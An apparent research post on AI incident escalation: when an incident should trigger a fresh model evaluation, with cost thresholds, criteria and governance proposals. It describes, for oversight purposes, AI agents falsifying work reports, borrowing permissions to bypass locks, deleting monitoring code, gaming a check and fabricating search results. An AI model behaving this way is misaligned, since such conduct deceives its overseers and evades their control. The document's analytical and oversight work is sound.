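The threshold also depends on whose losses count. If a developer would bear only $5 million of a $50 million loss and other people would bear the rest, the developer's own threshold is 10 percent. It would turn down every evaluation with a *q* between 1 and 10 percent, even though society as a whole would gain from it.

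A cheap preliminary investigation can improve the guesses about *q*. For example, suppose 100 incidents have an average *q* of 0.5 percent, so none seems worth evaluating. Investigators spend $10,000 per incident checking the logs and find that ten have a *q* of 4 percent and the rest have a *q* near zero. Evaluating those ten has an expected gain of $15 million after evaluation costs, compared with the $1 million spent on preliminary work.

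### What happened when researchers tried out escalation rules?

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tested a set of written rules on real AI incidents. The rules are meant for deciding when an incident needs an international response, rather than when to evaluate a model again, but many of the same wording problems come up.

They collected 27 possible considerations from AI laws, incident databases and other fields, and reduced them to eight criteria that reviewers apply in order:

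1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Does the law exclude this kind of incident, as it may for military uses?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal its weights, or did the developer lose control of it?
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones?
5. Has it caused a recognised kind of harm, and how severe is the harm?
6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
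7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness others may share?

If the answer to the third question is yes, reviewers escalate at once, even if nobody knows of any harm. A near miss can lead to an alert, which is a milder response.

The researchers worked through ten incidents, asking what evidence would have been available at each point and what small changes would have altered the outcome. They escalated five, issued an alert for two and discarded three. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events in which AI had a clear role, such as a Chinese-linked group's use of Claude Code for espionage. They discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved.

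One of the alerts shows how escalation differs from evaluation. An AI coding agent researched a volunteer who had rejected its code, then publicly attacked that person. Governments hardly need to coordinate over this, but evaluators would want to know how often the model behaves this way. They couldn't have found out, because nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model it ran on.

#### Missing definitions and missing data

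Gomez and colleagues concluded that a trigger can fail if nobody has defined the harm or if whoever applies the trigger lacks the data to detect it.

The researchers' severity scale was poorly suited to psychological distress, emotional dependence and loss of dignity. Two of the incidents involved such harms. Users of the chatbot Grok made about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images of people an hour, and OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The researchers escalated both incidents under the severity criterion, which requires at least level 4 out of 5, but they report that neither reached level 4 in any single category under the scale's numerical descriptions. Their own judgement, rather than the written rule, seems to have decided these two cases.

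Some legal definitions are also hard to apply because a developer can't check them directly. To decide whether an incident breached EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, a developer would have to list the obligations, work out what would breach each one, and find signs of a breach in its own data. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, suggest working through real cases in advance to find wording like this, then agreeing on something measurable to replace it.

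Different people hold different parts of the data about an incident. A developer can see that its model gave someone advice on a weapon, but not what the person did next. Patterns that involve several companies' models are visible only if the companies share data. Gomez and Machado add that intelligence agencies and journalists discovered some state influence campaigns that had left no signal in any developer's systems.

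The study used a small sample of ten incidents, chosen by the people who wrote the rules, and other reviewers might have judged some cases differently. The bigger limitation is that it was designed to find incidents that rules miss. Because all ten incidents were notable, the study can't show how many trivial ones the same rules would escalate, so it is better evidence about gaps in a trigger than about selectivity.

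### Four choices in writing a trigger

#### Actual or potential harm?

Actual harm is easier to establish than potential harm, since a developer can't easily dispute that a customer lost $3 million. But whether a trigger limited to actual harm fires depends on luck. *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response* (Whitford, 2026) identifies a gap in the US response to serious incidents during testing and training that pose no imminent catastrophic risk.

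According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), the database accepts "near harm" events, such as Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, and keeps a separate category for harms that have yet to occur or be detected. This distinction is useful for a trigger because a car running a red light is a specific event that people can investigate, whereas almost any AI system could cause harm one day.

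Potential harm isn't a sufficient trigger either. Security researchers took less than three minutes to get into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. Gomez and colleagues rated the actual harm at 2 or 3 out of 5 and the potential harm at 4 or 5. But the weakness was in the database, so testing a model again would have revealed little. Potential harm is a good way to estimate *L*, but reviewers also need a reason to question the model's behaviour or abilities.

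#### A list or judgement?

People can apply a list of specific events quickly, and they have fewer excuses for not acting. Countries must notify the World Health Organization of any case of smallpox, for example, without first estimating how far it will spread. Numerical thresholds can also help, such as those in the EU's rules for financial firms, where the thresholds for a major computer incident include 100,000 affected clients and more than 24 hours of disruption.

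A list of triggers misses events that nobody foresaw, and it can also include short phrases that require a judgement that is easy to overlook. One example is "loss of control", which Gomez and colleagues include among their grounds for immediate escalation.

A short list works best for deciding which incidents require a preliminary investigation. It could include stolen weights, unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, and any case of a model disabling its monitoring or falsifying its records. Reviewers should be free to add other incidents. They should also use their judgement about which investigations lead to a full evaluation, because the trigger would become broad again if every listed incident led straight to a full evaluation.

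#### One event or several?

Assessing incidents one at a time is simple, but it misses harm that builds up across many incidents. Gomez and colleagues would give a single image made with Grok a severity of 2 or 3, and millions of such images a 4 or 5.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) warns that when incidents are counted together, the raw count cannot show whether a system is more harmful or just used by more people. It proposes estimating exposure, meaning how much people use a system, separately from harm.

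Some harms also occur continuously. If the presence of distressed ChatGPT users were the trigger, it would be met every week and OpenAI would be evaluating its models permanently. Excluding those users would mean that nobody ever evaluated the problem. Gomez and colleagues propose an approach used by banks, which expect some fraud and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. The trigger would then be an unusual change in the rate, severity or distribution of the harm.

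Triggering an evaluation only after an unusual change is a good way to stay selective, but developers need a baseline to recognise one. They have mostly published occasional snapshots, and they measure different things. OpenAI counted users with signs of mental illness, while Anthropic looked for conversations that might leave people less able to think and act for themselves.

#### Harm or surprise?

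Here, an incident is surprising if it contradicts the developer's safety case. Surprise is the best available guide to *q*, because a developer whose argument for safety has failed may have to change its mind about the model. Severity is a better guide to *L*. A trigger needs both, since a surprising event with trivial consequences isn't worth a $500,000 evaluation.

Self-driving cars provide a precedent. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that the safety standard UL 4600 requires indicators that systematically collect possible violations of the claims in a safety case. For instance, a company might claim that its cars brake hard no more than a certain number of times per thousand miles, then check this on the road.

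Gomez and colleagues considered and rejected novelty as a criterion because it isn't sufficient alone and their criteria for patterns and near misses cover what matters about it. Leaving it out makes sense for an international response, since a strange event in one company's laboratory may not concern any other country. It is less convincing for evaluations, because their purpose is to learn something.

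Surprise can be hard to define, and a developer can avoid it by claiming very little in its safety case. Ortega's partial answer is to include a claim that the developer's list of risks is comprehensive. If a novice then uses the model to design and spread malware, the incident weakens that claim even if the safety case never mentioned malware. But somebody other than the developer still has to reject a safety case that is too vague for an incident to contradict.

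### Four incidents and a two-step trigger

A trigger with two steps can combine these choices. In the first step, the developer logs every event in which a model caused harm, acted without authorisation or got round a safeguard, including near misses and events during tests, and preserves the evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests scaling the supporting paperwork to an incident's severity, so a blocked command might need one line and a break-in several pages.

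In the second step, reviewers order a preliminary investigation if an event is on the short list or seems to contradict the safety case, either alone or as part of a cluster. They order a full evaluation only if the contradiction remains after that investigation and *q* × *L* exceeds *C*. They write down their reasons either way.

The four incidents below are invented, and so are the values of *q*. *L* is $50 million and *C* is $500,000 throughout.

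| Incident | *q* | *q* × *L* | Full evaluation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat of a known fault | 0.1% | $50,000 | No |
| Harmless but unexplained deception | 5% | $2.5 million | Yes |
| Serious misuse that the safety case foresaw | 0.5% | $250,000 | No |
| Cluster of small events | 3% | $1.5 million | Yes |

#### A repeat of a known fault

Suppose an agent deletes files outside its folder in May because a software tool gives it the wrong location, a fault the developer found in April and plans to repair in June. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) calls such a case an "incident variant", meaning that it shares the causes and AI systems of a known incident and produces similar harms. The developer adds the May incident to the existing record and perhaps brings the repair forward.

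If the same thing happened in July, after the repair, the answer could be different. The developer's explanation of the fault would look doubtful, and *q* might rise to 5 or 10 percent.

#### A harmless but unexplained deception

A company asks an agent to check 400 invoices. The agent reports that it has checked them all and gives a time for each check, but the logs show that it opened only 260. All the invoices turn out to be correct, so nobody loses anything.

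Falsified records are on the short list, so investigators look for an innocent cause. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten alarming behaviours that had such causes. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 made up search results because it interpreted the real ones, which contained planted defamatory claims, as an attack on it. In the invoice case, investigators spend two days checking whether a faulty tool told the agent that it had opened the other files, and find that none did.

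The safety case includes the claim that the model reports honestly on its own work, and customers rely on that. Evaluators now need to find out whether the model made a mistake or knowingly misled the user, because a clearer instruction might be enough to fix a confused model, but a model that knowingly deceives people could get around it.

#### A serious misuse that the safety case foresaw

Criminals use a model to help write ransomware and do $20 million of damage to a hospital group. Monitoring detects them after two days. The safety case had stated that the model could give this kind of help, that a few such cases a year were likely, and that monitoring would detect the users within three days.

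The developer must report the attack on hospitals immediately, help the police and block the users. It may also decide that the risk it accepted was too high. But it already knew what the model could do, so another capability evaluation would probably repeat the earlier result. Many people will find it odd to evaluate a model over invoices but not over an attack on hospitals. The US nuclear regulator made a similar distinction when it ordered no special inspection after a worker's death at the Clinton plant.

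If monitoring had taken six weeks, the incident would have contradicted the safety case. Even then, evaluators should test the monitoring first, since that would be the part of the argument that failed.

#### A cluster of small events

Over six weeks, 14 agents in five teams encounter a locked system and borrow another agent's permissions to get in. Each case is trivial, and a manager closes it within minutes. In the previous six weeks there were only three such cases.

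The developer first checks how much work the agents did. They completed 2 million tasks in the recent period and 1.9 million in the earlier one, so the rate has more than quadrupled. If the number of tasks had grown to 9 million, the rate would hardly have changed and there would be little reason to investigate. Chance alone would produce a rise this large a little under 1 percent of the time. A developer that watches several hundred patterns will therefore see a few such rises by chance in every period, which is another reason to start with a small investigation.

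Here the investigators find that all 14 agents ran on a new version of the model and reasoned similarly. According to the safety case, agents stop when they lack permission. An evaluation could lead the developer to return to the old version, so the result might well change a decision.

### Who should decide?

Some decisions can't wait for an evaluation. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) is an early proposal for what developers should do when a released model turns out to be dangerous. A developer could block certain users, limit how much anyone uses the model, remove features, prohibit high-stakes uses, or shut the model down. It would agree on the thresholds for these steps in advance. If someone used a model to design a dangerous new pathogen, for example, the developer would call an emergency meeting, keep the model running only for customers whose safety depended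 on it, and move everyone else to an older model.

These thresholds lead to restrictions rather than tests, but the two work well together because a restriction gives evaluators time. The proposal applies only if the developer controls access to the model, because the developer can't take back weights that people have already downloaded.

O'Brien and colleagues recommend automating a restriction when a person would be too slow, such as blocking text that explains how to make a pathogen. An evaluation takes weeks, so starting one automatically gains little. O'Brien and colleagues also want people to be able to act even if an incident meets none of the thresholds.

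They also suggest sharing the authority to act. At Toyota, any worker on the production line could pull a cord to stop it. But a production line can restart quickly, while a safety evaluation might take a month. If every employee of an AI company could order one, the trigger would be as broad as ever. It would be better to let any employee request a preliminary investigation and let fewer people order an evaluation.

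Medical trials are a closer model. O'Brien and colleagues describe how several companies paused their trials during the Covid-19 pandemic after a participant fell ill. The researcher running a trial must report such an event to the company, which informs the regulator and an independent safety board. Either the company or the board can pause the trial, but the company can't restart it alone. The board investigates and recommends whether to restart, and the regulator reviews its recommendation.

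An AI developer knows its models best but bears only part of the loss from its mistakes. An outside evaluator has less to lose from a bad result, though it may depend on the developer for access. Governments have legal authority but may lack expertise. Common Dreams reports that Arnold and Llerena believe no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts of the Hugging Face break-in. They want a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and work with groups such as METR.

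The developer could reasonably keep the log and carry out preliminary investigations, while the developer, an outside evaluator or a government body could each order an evaluation. The outside evaluator could have a fixed number of orders a year, perhaps five, so that it has to choose carefully. The government body's power could resemble the one in the FRONTIER Act, with an added duty to explain refusals.

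### How can an evaluation stay specific?

A well-chosen incident can still lead to a routine evaluation if the team just runs its standard tests. Before testing, evaluators should write down the question, the possible results, and the decision each result would lead to. For the invoice agent, they might ask, "In long tasks, does the model claim to have finished work that it skipped, and does it do so more often when nobody is likely to check?" If it does, the developer will stop selling it for unsupervised audits.

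METR and Redwood had written questions at OpenAI, including whether the agents actively tried to conceal what they did. OpenAI asked to add a question about whether the ExploitGym test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. That question was fair, but it was also the one most likely to make the models look good. Whoever orders the evaluation should therefore approve the questions.

The investigation in *If we had a misalignment warning shot* shows how to make a question testable. Researchers asked the AI model Kimi K2 Thinking to add an automatic check to some software, but existing errors in the code blocked its work. In 13 percent of runs, the model got round the check without fixing all the errors. It did this less often when there were fewer errors, as it should have if it was avoiding effort. If it was also trying to hide the shortcut, it should have chosen a narrower review of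 its work after cheating, but it did not. The researchers concluded that the model was lazy but found no substantial evidence of misalignment, though they admitted that it might have recognised the test.

An investigation's scope should depend on the incident rather than on a date. OpenAI's cut-off date of July 13 kept METR and Redwood from examining later events, in which OpenAI says agents compromised more of its own systems. It would have made more sense to limit the investigation to one way of getting around controls and follow that method wherever it led. Evaluators should be able to extend the scope if they explain in writing how the new material bears on the question.

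An evaluation also needs a closing condition. Evaluators might stop once they have seen the behaviour often enough to confirm it, or once the model has completed 300 varied runs without showing it, which would put the rate in those conditions below about 1 percent. If the money runs out first, they should record the question as unresolved. They should then retire the test or deliberately add it to the periodic tests. If 20 evaluations a year each left one test behind, the developer would have 100 extra tests to run after five years, and people would probably have forgotten why most of them existed.

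#### Publishing the yield

Each year, developers should publish how many incidents they logged, investigated and evaluated, and how many evaluations changed a conclusion or a decision. People could then check the reviewers' estimates of *q*. If reviewers gave 40 evaluated incidents a *q* of 10 percent each, about four of the evaluations should have changed something. If none did, the estimates were probably too high, because the chance of that result would be only about 1.5 percent if they were right.

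With a threshold of 1 percent, though, a yield of 5 percent could be perfectly healthy.

#### Checking the incidents that nobody evaluated

The yield doesn't account for important incidents that reviewers dismissed, so an outsider should re-examine a sample of the dismissed incidents. A small random sample won't include many of the important ones. Suppose reviewers dismissed 2,000 incidents, including ten that mattered. If an outsider picks 60 at random, the chance of picking at least one of the ten is only about 26 percent.

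The outsider can do much better by concentrating on borderline cases. If eight of the ten are among 200 incidents that the reviewers found difficult, a sample of 50 from that group has about a 90 percent chance of including at least one of the eight. The rest of the sample should still come from the other incidents, or a developer could hide a case by calling it easy.

### What could go wrong?

#### Developers may play incidents down

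Gomez and colleagues point out that developers are usually the only ones who can see a dangerous event before it causes harm, but have the least incentive to report it. A developer that wants to avoid an evaluation could describe a deception as a formatting error.

If a report doesn't automatically lead to a test, developers have no reason to hide an incident at the first step of the trigger, but they still do at the second, where an honest description may delay a release. Companies' concern for their reputations doesn't solve this, because an incident that no outsider knows about can't damage a reputation. OpenAI's officials, for example, kept quiet about the German wiki.

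Outside review is a better answer, provided the reviewers can read the original logs and not only the developer's summaries. They should also search some of the agents' ordinary activity for events that the developer never logged. A regulator could then fine a developer for a classification that no reasonable reviewer would defend, though some ambiguous cases will still get through.

#### Officials may use their discretion politically

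An official could order repeated evaluations to delay a company that had criticised the government, or ignore incidents at a company that supported it. US officials don't yet have the power to order these evaluations, so there is no record of how they would use it.

Officials could use their discretion to harass some companies and favour others, but a fully automatic trigger would either be too broad or miss unforeseen events. Appointing experts would not be enough to prevent abuse, since experts can have political superiors. Requiring an outside evaluator to agree that the written question is a real one would make harassment harder, as would letting the company keep selling the model during the evaluation unless there were separate grounds for a restriction. Publishing the reasons for refusals to order an evaluation would help expose favouritism, though officials might have to withhold some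 details for security.

#### A yield target may punish useful negative results

If a developer rewards its evaluators for a high yield, they will choose incidents where the evaluation's result is already obvious, and they may exaggerate small findings. A low target doesn't fix this, because evaluators will still aim for it. Developers should publish the yield without setting a target.

Many negative results are useful and should still count toward the yield. Suppose a model deletes the code that monitors it, and the developer prepares an expensive set of controls. If evaluators find that the model was only trying to make the program faster, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them may be enough. The evaluation would then have changed a decision and saved money, even though it found no misalignment.

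Developers should also publish the results of evaluations that lead to no changes, since another company with a similar incident might then be able to skip the same evaluation.
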